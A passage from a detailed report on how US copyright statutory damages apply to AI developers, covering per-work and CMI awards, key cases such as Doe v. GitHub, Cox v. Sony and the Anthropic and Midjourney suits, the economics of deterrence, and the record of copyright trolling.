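- The other filter blocks 9,900 songs completely and ignores the remaining 100. It lets through the same 10,000 copies, but they come from only 100 songs, so minimum damages fall to $75,000.

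Under the per-work rule, a company reduces its damages much more by blocking some works entirely than by reducing copying of all works. That may suit music, since a publisher can send a list of its songs. It is less helpful for text the model has memorized without anyone noticing, because nobody knows to list it.

Blocking a song after the model has recited it also does little to reduce the number of awards. The company still has other reasons to block it, since continuing to output it after a complaint is evidence of willfulness, a court can order the company to stop, and copies made after a judgment could lead to a new suit.

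Users could increase the number of awards, because separately liable infringers each owe one, while jointly liable infringers share one. A user who asks for the lyrics and publishes them may also infringe. If all million users were separately liable for the same song, they would owe at least $750 million in total. But the owner would have to identify and sue each user, and some users would have a good fair use defence.

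An owner might instead argue that the company is jointly liable with each user and owes a separate award for each one. That would bring back the multiplication of awards that the per-work rule was meant to prevent. The verdict against the internet provider Cox Communications, whose subscribers had shared music illegally, did not multiply awards this way. It covered 10,017 works, although the record companies' detection firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers.

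### Damages for every violation

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act prohibits removing copyright management information (CMI), such as an author's name or licence terms, and distributing works while knowing that CMI has been removed. In both cases, the defendant must know, or have reason to know, that the act will help or conceal an infringement. Under section 1203, the owner can recover between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, even for an unregistered work.

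Samuelson explains that Congress chose this range in 1998 because it worried that people who removed copyright management information (CMI) would enable exact copies to spread widely. The range produces very different totals from the per-work rule. The table assumes that each recital of a song is one CMI violation.

| | Copies | Copyright infringement, per work | CMI, per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
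| One song, a million users | 1,000,000 | $750 to $150,000 | $2.5 billion to $25 billion |
| 10,000 songs, one user each | 10,000 | $7.5 million to $1.5 billion | $25 million to $250 million |

*Doe v. GitHub* shows how a complaint can turn such a rule into billions of dollars. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects and developed Copilot with OpenAI. Copilot's model trained on public projects, many of which other programmers may reuse if they keep the author's name and the licence. Several programmers sued because Copilot sometimes suggested code without this information. They did not allege copyright infringement. Their complaint, which Samuelson quotes, estimated the damages in four steps:

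1. Microsoft reported 1.2 million Copilot users in June 2022.
2. The plaintiffs assumed that each user had received just one unlawful output, in up to fifteen months of use.
3. They counted three violations per output, because Copilot had left out the attribution, the copyright notice and the licence terms. That makes 3.6 million violations.
4. At the minimum of $2,500 each, the total is $9 billion.

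The plaintiffs' figure of one output per user was a guess, though they presented it as cautious. If only one user in a hundred had received such an output, the total would be $90 million. The third step is also debatable, because a court could treat the three omissions as one violation, which would cut $9 billion to $3 billion. Under the per-work rule, GitHub would have owed at most $150,000 if all 1.2 million outputs had copied the same registered program.

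### How courts have treated CMI claims

Courts have rejected most of these claims against AI companies, though not always for the same reason. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the GitHub claim because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Later that year, a New York judge dismissed a suit by two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, which had accused OpenAI of training on their articles without the copyright information. The judge found that the sites had not shown a concrete injury, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024).

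In April 2025, Judge Stein let the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed with their claims that OpenAI had removed CMI. He dismissed the *Times*' version of that claim, every CMI claim against Microsoft, and all claims about distributing works without CMI.

The Ninth Circuit, which had taken the GitHub appeal to decide whether section 1202 requires identical copies, ruled in September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote that the programmers had standing to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But he concluded that Copilot generates new code that never had a name attached, so it does not remove a name from an existing copy. The complaint had included almost verbatim examples, so on this reasoning even a very close copy may not violate the ban on removal.

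Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The programmers had also argued that the defendants removed the information while preparing the training data. The court did not consider this argument because it held that they had forfeited it, so another plaintiff can still raise it. The technology trade association CCIA therefore overstated the ruling when it wrote in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI Training". The GitHub plaintiffs also have claims for breach of contract, which do not carry statutory damages.

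### Should only identical outputs count?

Before the Ninth Circuit ruled, Bersh proposed that an AI developer should be liable under section 1202 only if an output exactly matches training data. She was concerned that the section is broader than ordinary copyright law. It does not require registration, nor does it expressly require the copied material to be original enough for copyright. Courts also disagree about whether fair use is a defence. The judge in *Kadrey* held that it was, but an earlier decision in New Jersey held that it was not.

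Bersh bases the proposal on the section's intent requirement. Congress wanted the law to spare broadcasters who could not practically keep every credit. She argues that AI developers are in a similar position, since training requires separating text from its CMI and nobody can usefully credit hundreds of thousands of works beside each output. She thinks an exact copy is different because the developer could have avoided it.

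In the GitHub appeal, publishers and authors had already objected to an identical-copy rule. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and two other groups in a brief arguing that Judge Tigar's version of the rule conflicted with the law's text and purpose and with international treaties. They worried especially about written works, which are easy to alter. Under the rule, someone could remove a journalist's byline, change a few words and escape liability.

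That objection is serious if the rule applies to everyone. It is weaker against Bersh's version, which covers only AI models, but a developer could still program its model to vary a few words in every long quotation. Her proposal also leaves the counting rule unchanged, so a developer could still owe $2.5 billion if its model recited one song word for word to a million users.

### Circumvention

The neighbouring section 1201 prohibits circumventing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to a work. Section 1203 sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. These claims usually concern how a developer collected its corpus, not what its model produces, but the damages can also add up quickly. If a developer bypassed a paywall to copy a million articles and a court counted each article as a separate act, the developer would owe at least $200 million.

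The law requires an actual barrier to access. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's operator asks automated crawlers not to visit. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 because the file does not control access, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). A crawler can ignore robots.txt and load the page anyway.

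### If the user is the infringer

Everything so far assumes that the AI company itself makes the infringing copy. If a court decides that the user makes it, the owner needs a theory of secondary liability to hold the company responsible for the user's infringement. The Supreme Court made one such theory much harder to use in *Cox v. Sony*.

Sony and other music companies sued Cox because it kept providing internet access to subscribers who it knew were sharing music illegally. They pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it was told about. The jury found willful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. The minimum award would have been $7.5 million.

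An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that holding in March in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It held that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. The owner can prove intent by showing either that the company actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

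All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. The Authors Guild complains in *The Supreme Court Ruled Against Copyright Owners in Cox v. Sony* that the Court discarded a long-standing rule against knowingly contributing to infringement.

A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so copyright owners will usually have to prove that the AI company encouraged infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that AI companies will be harder to hold liable for what their users do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the *Times* dropped that claim within three months.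 In August, Judge Stein refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add a new contributory claim against Microsoft.

Contributory claims have survived where a company did something more specific. MiniMax advertised Hailuo AI with pictures of the studios' characters and called it a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The judge held that this was enough at an early stage to allege encouragement. In a suit against the chipmaker Nvidia, the plaintiffs pointed to scripts in its AI development software that downloaded a dataset containing their books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that the claim survived because of those scripts, not the software as a whole.

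*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and could have stopped it. The appeals court had found that Cox did not profit directly, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many AI subscriptions also have flat fees, but a copyright owner might show that some customers subscribe because they want pictures of famous characters. An AI company can also inspect and block its model's outputs more easily than an internet provider can control what people download.

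The most important issue is probably whether the company infringes directly. Cox carried files that its subscribers chose to share. An AI company trains the model, and if it also runs the model as an online service, its own computers generate the copy. The MiniMax judge allowed a direct claim over outputs to proceed alongside the contributory one. A company that only publishes a model for people to run on their own computers has a better argument that the users make the copies. If that argument succeeds and the company did not encourage infringement, it may owe nothing for outputs, even if its model can reproduce many works.

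### Songs and film characters

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic in federal court in Northern California at the end of August 2026. They accuse the company of downloading lyrics and sheet music from shadow libraries, scraping licensed lyrics sites, training Claude on the material, and reproducing lyrics in Claude's outputs. They also sued two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Holding the founders jointly liable with the company would not increase the number of awards.

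Hong (2026) reports in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that the publishers want up to $150,000 for each song and up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright management information (CMI). They say the suit covers thousands of songs, if not tens of thousands. For 10,000 songs, the maximum would be $1.5 billion for infringement and another $250 million if Anthropic removed the information once from each song. The publishers' law firm had filed a suit for other publishers in January over more than 20,000 works, seeking more than $3 billion, which is about the number of works multiplied by the maximum award per work.

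Anthropic replied that the new suit repeats earlier allegations, and the company relies on the *Bartz* ruling that training is fair use. That defence may not cover lyrics that Claude gives to users, so the publishers could still claim one award for each song Claude recited if Anthropic has no other defence. Their CMI claims became harder to win two weeks after they sued, when the Ninth Circuit decided *GitHub*. They would do better to argue that Anthropic removed CMI from its training data, since the court left that question open.

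*Disney v. Midjourney* involves similar claims about images. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued separately in September, and the court has since combined the two cases. The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their characters in training and of distributing copies to its subscribers. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) observes that most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training.

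In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*. The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied in August that the studios had not identified any clear encouragement by Midjourney. The direct claims would remain even if Midjourney won this motion.

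The two sides are still gathering evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a post on a site that tracks these suits, reports that a magistrate judge approved a procedure for sharing Midjourney's training data on September 29. Under the procedure, Midjourney copies the images and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. The studios can then check which of their films and pictures Midjourney trained on. That would help them prove access for the output claims and could add works to the training claims.

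## Do per-work damages deter unlicensed copying by the right amount?

The standard economic test compares damages with the harm from the copying and the chance that the infringer has to pay for it:

damages = harm ÷ chance of paying

If every infringer had to pay, damages equal to the harm would deter copying by the right amount, because a company would copy a work only when it gained more than the owner lost. But some infringers escape, because nobody notices the copying or nobody can afford to sue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only if the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

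Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. For $5,000, the firm could change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage, which saves society $10,000 on average. If the firm has only a 25% chance of having to pay after a leak, the change saves it $2,500 on average, so it won't make the change. Multiplying damages by four raises the firm's average saving to $10,000, the same as society's, so the firm will make the change.

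### A book and a web page

Suppose, for illustration, that an author lost a $2,500 licence fee and the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay. The right award is then $5,000. The fee is realistic, since Microsoft offered $5,000 a book in 2024 to train AI on HarperCollins titles, with half going to the author, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. Counting the publisher's half as well would double the right award to $10,000. Both awards are well inside the ordinary range of $750 to $30,000.

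Suppose the owner of a web page would have accepted $1 and the developer has a 10% chance of having to pay. The right award is $10, but the ordinary minimum is $750, which is 75 times as much. That minimum would be right only if developers paid for one in every 750 such pages they copied.

Most web pages are not registered, so their owners can't claim statutory damages. If one page in 75 were registered, a liable developer would owe an average of $10 per page, which happens to be the right total. But one owner in 75 would receive $750, and the rest would have to prove a loss of $1.

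The chance of paying used in the formula should be the chance that a developer pays for copying that was unlawful, and the 50% and 10% above are chances of this kind. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department urged the court hearing the *New York Times* case to reject broad theories of liability for training. If the court agrees, developers will be less likely to pay for training. Putting that lower chance into the formula would produce higher damages, which is absurd if the chance fell because training is fair use, since a developer that wins on fair use has not escaped damages it owed.

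### Why owners say proof of loss is not enough

Copyright owners have good reason to think that many infringers escape liability. A developer knows what is in its training corpus, but an author usually has to sue to find out. After suing Midjourney, Disney and Universal waited 15 months for a court-approved procedure to inspect its training data.

Even an author who knows about the copying will struggle to prove the loss. In written answers to senators' questions, the novelist David Baldacci said that AI companies deprive authors of licence income, help users produce copycat books, flood the market with cheap books and encourage piracy (Baldacci 2025). If he is right, a licence fee understates the harm. But leaving any one novel out of the training data would hardly change how many AI-written books appear. An author suing for damages normally has to prove the loss traceable to their own book,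 which could be close to zero even if the total loss from all the copying is large. Copyright also does not generally protect authors against competition from books that copy nothing of theirs.

The developer's profits are no easier to trace to individual works. If a model earns $1 billion and was trained on ten million works, an equal split gives $100 of revenue per work, before deducting the cost of computers and staff. But nothing about training suggests that the works contributed equally, and an expert could probably defend almost any other split.

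Brady, Germano and Sprigman (2022), in *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act*, accept that these problems are a common justification for statutory damages, but doubt that courts consider them when setting awards. They found no obvious link between how hard a loss was to prove and how much the court awarded. They add that an owner who claims actual damages can also recover the infringer's profits and sometimes attorney's fees, and that these already deter infringement. This argument is weaker for a training corpus, because the profits are so hard to trace.

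Cost keeps many authors from suing. The Authors Guild's *Opting out of the Anthropic Settlement* warned members that expenses in a separate suit could reach a million dollars or more, on top of a lawyer's share of 30% or 35%. Suppose 500 authors sue over one book each and win $3,000 a book, the median that Brady and colleagues found for awards covering more than twelve works. Of the $1.5 million total, expenses take $1 million and a 30% share takes $450,000, which leaves each author $100. With a 35% share, nothing is left unless the court also makes the developer pay the authors' legal fees.

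A class action removes much of this problem. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes how three authors could represent the owners of nearly half a million works. This sharply raised the chance that Anthropic would have to pay for those books. Under the formula, damages per book should fall as that chance rises, but the statutory range is the same for a class as for a single author.

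Copyright owners also argue that infringement should cost more than a licence, since otherwise nobody would buy one. The Copyright Alliance, whose members include record labels and music publishers, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that licences could protect AI companies from expensive litigation, but most of the works they used were still unlicensed. The Authors Guild (2025) predicted in comments to the White House that piracy would prove "far more costly and uncertain for AI companies than a licensing model". It said licences for books and journalism were readily available and cost little compared with data centres and electricity.

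*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that a company may choose to infringe if it expects a settlement or statutory damages to cost less than bargaining with millions of owners. For books, publishers can do much of the bargaining, so this is a reason to keep damages high enough to make infringing the more expensive choice. But if a web page is worth $1 and reaching an agreement costs $20, a licence makes sense for neither side, and a large penalty just keeps the page out of the corpus. That may be a reason to keep damages low for such pages. Software might make these deals cheaper, but *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which is optimistic about AI agents bargaining with each other, does not expect them to secure meaningful payment for every work in a corpus.

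The Authors Guild partly agrees. It does not think AI companies need to license everything on the open internet, because people often write social media posts, user comments and company web pages without expecting to sell them. The Copyright Act does not make this distinction, so a company web page registered in time qualifies for the same minimum award as a novel.

### How far awards stray from the harm

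In her column for Communications of the ACM, Samuelson objects that statutory damages need not be related to the owner's loss. She thinks the loss from training on works that are freely available online may be tiny or zero, though she acknowledges the plaintiffs' reply that AI outputs may reduce demand for the originals.

Judges often tie awards to the loss when they know what it is. Brady and colleagues examined 277 awards in contested cases from 2009 to 2020. For songs performed publicly without permission, such as in bars and restaurants, judges awarded an average of 2.4 times the unpaid licence fee when the owner showed what it was. That is the right multiple if about 42% of infringers pay damages. The average for television rights was 2.3 times the fee, based on only five awards. For photographs, there was no relationship between the fee and the award.

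The median award for printed works was $1,214, less than half the $2,500 fee the author lost in the illustration. But a quarter of the awards exceeded $30,000, which raised the average to $30,038. A company that can absorb a large award should care about the average. With a 50% chance of having to pay, it would expect to lose about $15,000 per book, six times the author's lost fee. So the median award deters too little, while the average deters too much. This group had only 24 awards, and few awards of any kind covered more than a hundred works, so neither figure is a forecast for a training corpus.

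Courts can award more than $30,000 per work only if the infringement was willful. In the sample that Brady and colleagues used, 155 of the 277 awards (56%) involved willful infringement. Depoorter (2019) calculated that courts found willfulness in only 2% of owners' wins, which would make awards above $30,000 a remote risk. The two studies cover different sets of cases, and the 56% figure is probably the better guide for an AI developer that fights an infringement suit to a verdict, since it comes from contested cases in which a court awarded statutory damages. When juries found willful infringement, the middle half of their awards ran from $9,250 to $100,000 per work.

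Large awards do the most harm when a company can't tell in advance whether its conduct is lawful. Craswell explains that if companies are sure to pay nothing when they comply with the law, no penalty, however high, will discourage lawful conduct. But if a careful company might still lose in court, a higher penalty gives it more reason to avoid conduct that may be lawful and useful.

Brady and colleagues illustrate this with *Google v. Oracle*, a case about Google's use of parts of the Java programming language in its phone software. A trial judge held that copyright did not protect the parts Google had copied, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. A jury then found fair use, the appeals court reversed that too, and the Supreme Court sided with Google. A smaller company might have given up on the product long before the case ended.

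A developer that trains on public web pages is in a similar position. One that takes books from a shadow library has less excuse, because it could buy them. The law on such downloading is not completely settled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World notes that the judge in *Kadrey* considered Meta's downloading together with its purpose of training, whereas Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's downloading as a separate use. But a developer that buys its books avoids the dispute over piracy, so a severe penalty for using shadow libraries is unlikely to discourage much useful work.

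The formula also assumes that the chance of paying stays the same whatever the developer does. Suppose a developer's corpus causes $6 million of harm and the developer has a 50% chance of paying damages. Dropping a pirated collection would cut the harm to $5 million and the chance to 25%. If damages equal the harm, with no multiplier, the developer's expected payment falls from $3 million to $1.25 million. It saves $1.75 million by preventing $1 million of harm, so it already has more than enough reason to drop the collection. Craswell argues that for this reason the best penalty is often lower than the formula gives, and occasionally lower than the harm itself.

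### Startups and giants

Samuelson warned that statutory damages could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. The threat of bankruptcy can also weaken deterrence. A startup with $5 million would lose all of it if it had to pay the minimum award for 6,667 works, so it has nothing more to lose by copying another million. A company that can pay the whole judgment still has a reason to leave out each additional work.

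The Authors Guild replies that AI companies can afford to pay, and in October 2025 it cited valuations of $183 billion for Anthropic and $500 billion for OpenAI. That answers the complaint for the largest developers, but Samuelson doubts that startups and nonprofits could afford substantial licence fees either. Licensing 100,000 books at $5,000 each would cost $500 million. Lower damages would protect a small developer from ruin if it misjudged the law, but they would not help it pay for licensed books.

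Even a large company may be the wrong target for punishment. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers instead of the employees who did wrong. Their point also applies to the part of a statutory award that exceeds what compensation and deterrence require. For example, an engineer who downloaded a pirate library may have left the company years before it pays damages.

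### What developers do differently

Copyright owners' groups praised the *Bartz* settlement as a deterrent. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, said it sent the message that AI companies cannot build models from pirate sources, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*. In an article for Suffolk University, Caesar cites a commentator who advised other developers that how they collect data can matter as much as what they build with it.

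The *Bartz* settlement did not produce an immediate rush to buy licences. The Authors Guild wrote the next month that publishers were offering licences but that, as it understood, the big AI companies had turned down most recent offers. This is one side's account, and a month is a short time. Still, the companies had little reason to accept, because the *Bartz* ruling let them train on books they paid for, as NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* explains. Anthropic was buying and scanning books before it settled, so the settlement can't have prompted that, although fear of being sued might have.

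Many licences are also older than the settlement. *Le Monde*, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and Dotdash Meredith all announced deals with OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Statutory damages may have encouraged OpenAI to sign, but so may the risk of losing its models. Four of the 16 complaints that Samuelson had counted by 2024 asked courts to order the destruction of models trained on the plaintiffs' works, and *The New York Times* sought the destruction of every GPT model that incorporated its articles. Judges can refuse such orders, but a company might pay a lot to avoid even a small risk of one. The threat of bad publicity could also encourage licensing, and no one has measured how much each threat contributed.

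Some licensing deals would make sense without the threat of statutory damages. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for content that Reddit's users wrote. Few people register their Reddit posts with the Copyright Office, so Reddit could hardly have threatened Google with statutory damages for millions of them. Google is presumably paying for reliable access to new posts.

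The size of the *Bartz* settlement is much easier to attribute to statutory damages. With the training claim gone, the authors might have been able to prove only the lost sale of one copy of each book. At $15 a book, that would be about $7 million for the whole class, and Anthropic paid roughly 200 times as much. Publicity and the fear of an injunction seem unlikely to account for most of the difference. AI companies' lobbyists evidently drew the same conclusion. By late October 2025, they had turned their attention to statutory damages and wanted President Trump's support, according to Complete Music Update (2025).

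### Comparing the range with licence prices

Most licences for training data are private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected prices from public announcements, company filings and press reports. The table applies the formula to their prices, and to the illustrative $1 web page, for two different chances of paying.

| Work | Licence price | Right award if half of infringers pay | Right award if a tenth pay |
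|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book | $5,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 minutes of video | $100 to $400 | $200 to $800 | $1,000 to $4,000 |
| Independent music track | €0.30 to €2 | €0.60 to €4 | €3 to €20 |
| Web page (assumed price) | $1 | $2 | $10 |

The book price comes from a single deal, which covers three years of training and which authors could refuse. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, told Publishers Weekly that HarperCollins had agreed to treat the deal as a one-off (*Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal*, 2024). The music and video prices are for bulk purchases, and a famous song or a feature film would presumably cost far more.

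Licence prices also depend on the law. ProMarket observes that developers' need for licences depends on whether training is fair use, which may itself depend partly on whether licensing is practical. A developer that buys a licence today is partly paying to avoid a lawsuit, so higher statutory damages could raise the price. Using that price as proof that the damages were right would then be circular.

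Published prices for news are lump sums. Dotdash Meredith receives $16 million a year from OpenAI, and News Corp is due more than $250 million over five years. If the Dotdash Meredith deal covered 100,000 articles, the annual fee would be $160 per article, and the right award would be $320 if half of infringers paid or $1,600 if a tenth did. If it covered a million articles, the awards would be $32 and $160. The $750 minimum could be reasonable for an article that few publishers could replace, but it looks much too high for an ordinary article in a large archive.

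The per-work rule comes closest to the right amount for commercially published books, if the owner's loss includes a training licence. A jury can award $5,000 or $10,000 per book, but it might award as little as $750 or as much as $150,000. If the owner loses only the sale of a $15 copy, $750 is the right award only if one infringer in 50 pays. That rate could be realistic for an unsuspected company that secretly downloads from a shadow library, but not for a developer already facing a class action.

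The statutory minimum is far too high for cheap works that developers need in huge numbers, such as web pages and most independent music tracks. Even if a license costs €2 a track, the minimum would deter copying by the right amount only if about one infringer in 300 paid it. A jury could not reduce the award to the right amount, because even an innocent infringer owes at least $200 per work.

Copying unregistered books carries too little risk for developers, because the authors have to prove their losses and pay for the lawsuit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,000 for each listed book, but only about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1.5 million English-language works it took.

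## How does copyright trolling work, and what does its record show?

When damages far exceed the price of a work, infringement can earn the copyright owner more than sales do. In 2015 the pornography producer Malibu Media charged $99.95 for a year's access to its films, according to Balganesh and Gelbach's *Debunking the Myth of the Copyright Troll Apocalypse* (2016). People accused of sharing films online usually paid $2,000 to $4,000 to end a lawsuit, according to Sag's *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* (2015). Before costs, a $3,000 settlement brought in about as much as 30 one-year subscriptions.

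Copyright trolling means bringing infringement claims in bulk to make money, and offering to settle for less than a defence would cost. Most evidence about it comes from suits against people accused of sharing films through BitTorrent, a system for passing large files between computers.

### Who counts as a troll?

The legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh proposed defining copyright trolls by who they are, as businesses that systematically enforce copyrights in which they have acquired only a limited interest. The standard example is Righthaven, a Nevada company that took over newspapers' claims against bloggers who had reposted their articles. Copyright owners usually ignore many trivial infringements, but a company that makes its money from lawsuits has no reason to ignore them.

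Sag objects that this definition misses most trolling. The plaintiffs in BitTorrent suits usually own their films outright, and a law firm that works for a share of the settlements has much the same incentives as a company that acquires claims. He therefore defines trolling by conduct, as suing to create an independent stream of revenue rather than to obtain compensation or deter infringement. Typical signs are systematically asserting rights the plaintiff doesn't have, making poorly supported claims or seeking disproportionate remedies.

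Under this definition, the same kind of lawsuit can be trolling or not, depending on the motive. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sent demands to more than 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. Sag does not call this trolling, because the record companies wanted to steer people back to buying music. In 2010, Voltage Pictures began suing people over its film *The Hurt Locker*, eventually naming 24,500 defendants. Its lawyers said openly that they wanted to create a revenue stream.

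Balganesh and Gelbach reply that Sag's signs are hard to apply. The Copyright Office doesn't examine claims the way a patent office does, so the exact scope of an owner's rights is often unclear until a court rules. Later evidence may prove a claim that looked weak at the start. Many respectable owners also ask for statutory damages far above their loss. Balganesh and Gelbach conclude that Sag's real objection is to the revenue stream, and point out that the law does not generally forbid making a business of litigation.

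Motive is hard to prove, since few lawyers are as candid as Voltage's. What a plaintiff does when a defendant refuses to pay is easier to observe. Civil Beat's *Porn Producer Is Waging War in Honolulu Against Alleged Copyright Pirates* (2024) quotes Judge Royce Lamberth, who wrote that a copyright troll runs back under its bridge when someone confronts it in court. A plaintiff that drops most contested cases is probably not relying on winning them.

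Judges have found Sag's approach useful despite the objections. Sag reports on his own website, in *Copyright Trolling*, that dozens of federal decisions have cited his work on the subject, including one by the Seventh Circuit in 2017.

### From an IP address to a settlement

BitTorrent splits a film into thousands of pieces. People who want the film join a "swarm", in which each computer downloads the pieces it lacks and uploads the ones it has. Other members of the swarm can see each computer's IP address, a number that identifies its internet connection. Sag and Haskell (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, describe how a plaintiff turns these numbers into money:

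1. It monitors swarms and logs the IP addresses that appear to be sharing its film.
2. It sues the people behind them as "John Does", the usual placeholder for defendants whose names the plaintiff doesn't know.
3. It asks the judge for permission to subpoena the internet providers, which match each IP address to an account holder. Many providers may not reveal these names without a court order.
4. It writes to the account holders, threatens them with very large statutory damages and offers to settle for a few thousand dollars.
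5. It settles with as many as it can and abandons nearly all the rest, often without ever formally serving them with the lawsuit.

Malibu filed 5,982 suits between 2012 and 2016 and paid more than $2.3 million in filing fees alone.

The evidence in such a suit can be weak. An IP address identifies the person who pays the internet bill, but the person who downloaded the film may be a relative, a flatmate or a neighbour on an open wireless network. The plaintiff's log may also show only that a download began, not that anyone obtained the whole film. In a Michigan case that Sag cites, the plaintiff's own lawyer said that about 95% of defendants claim someone else did it. Investigating each claim would take time and money, and the business depends on spending little of either on each case.

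Justin Hughes, a law professor quoted in Courthouse News' *Porno pirates are thrust of copyright debate* (2025), thinks this criticism is unfair. He argues that nobody has enough evidence for a trial when they send a demand letter, and that the purpose of discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, is to gather it. This is a good defence of plaintiffs who go on to gather the evidence, but a weaker one of plaintiffs who end the case as soon as the defendant pays or refuses.

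### Why an innocent person pays

A defendant who wants to lose as little money as possible will settle when

S < C + pD

S is the settlement price, C is the cost of defence, p is the defendant's chance of losing, and D is the award after a loss, including any of the plaintiff's legal fees that the court orders the defendant to pay.

Suppose a plaintiff demands $4,000 from an innocent account holder. A minimal defence costs $5,000, and there is a 5% chance that the court wrongly orders the account holder to pay $100,000 (the 5% and the $100,000 are Sag's figures). The expected cost of fighting is $5,000 + 5% × $100,000, or $10,000, so it is cheaper to pay the $4,000.

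In this example, the defendant would settle even if D were zero, because the defence alone costs more than the settlement. But D still matters, partly because a court can make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. If the innocent defendant is sure to get the $5,000 back after winning, the expected cost of defence falls to $250, because the defendant bears it only in the 5% of cases that end in a loss.

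| | Expected cost of defence | Expected award | Total | Pay $4,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award of $100,000, no fees recovered | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Award of $100,000, fees recovered after a win | $250 | $5,000 | $5,250 | Yes |
| Award of $20, fees recovered after a win | $250 | $1 | $251 | No |

The $20 in the last row is roughly what a copy of a film costs. If the plaintiff could win only that much, being able to recover legal fees would be enough to make an innocent person fight, but it isn't enough when $100,000 is at stake.

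Statutory damages also make it expensive to admit infringement in court. A defendant who owed only $20 could admit the claim and pay, though the court might add legal fees. But the statute ordinarily sets a minimum of $750 per film. In a 2013 case that Balganesh and Gelbach discuss, Judge Michael Baylson observed that many judges start from that minimum and triple it. At that rate, someone who admitted sharing five films would owe $11,250 before legal fees, much more than the usual settlement.

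A large possible award also makes the plaintiff's threat to sue more believable. Few people would expect a company to pay a $400 filing fee to win $20, but they might well expect it to pay that fee for a chance at $150,000.

For a well-informed defendant with a 5% chance of owing $2,250 for one film, the expected award is about $112, and the main reason to settle is the cost of defence. The threat of $150,000 works best on people who don't know how rarely courts award it, which is one reason Sag and Haskell blame trolling partly on defendants' lack of information.

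When settlement demands are this low, the plaintiff gains little by finding out who is guilty. A guilty defendant with a 90% chance of losing $100,000 would rationally pay up to $95,000 to settle, but a demand of $4,000 is low enough for the innocent to pay too. Defence lawyers told Sag and Haskell that as many as a third of their clients were innocent. Sag and Haskell reviewed a number of cases in detail and found this estimate plausible, though the lawyers had an interest in making it.

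### What the court records show

Sag collected the copyright suits filed in the federal district courts from 2001 to mid-2014 and identified the John Doe suits by hand. He generally checked at least one complaint from each plaintiff to see whether it concerned pornography. He and Haskell later published filing counts up to 2016. The suit counts in the table come from the later study. The defendant counts for 2010 to 2013 come from Sag's first study, whose suit counts differ slightly.

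| Year | Defendants in John Doe suits | John Doe suits | All copyright suits | John Doe share of suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 41,025 | 77 | 1,983 | 4% |
| 2011 | 43,632 | 452 | 2,348 | 19% |
| 2012 | 30,666 | 1,401 | 3,230 | 43% |
| 2013 | 22,239 | 1,776 | 3,833 | 46% |
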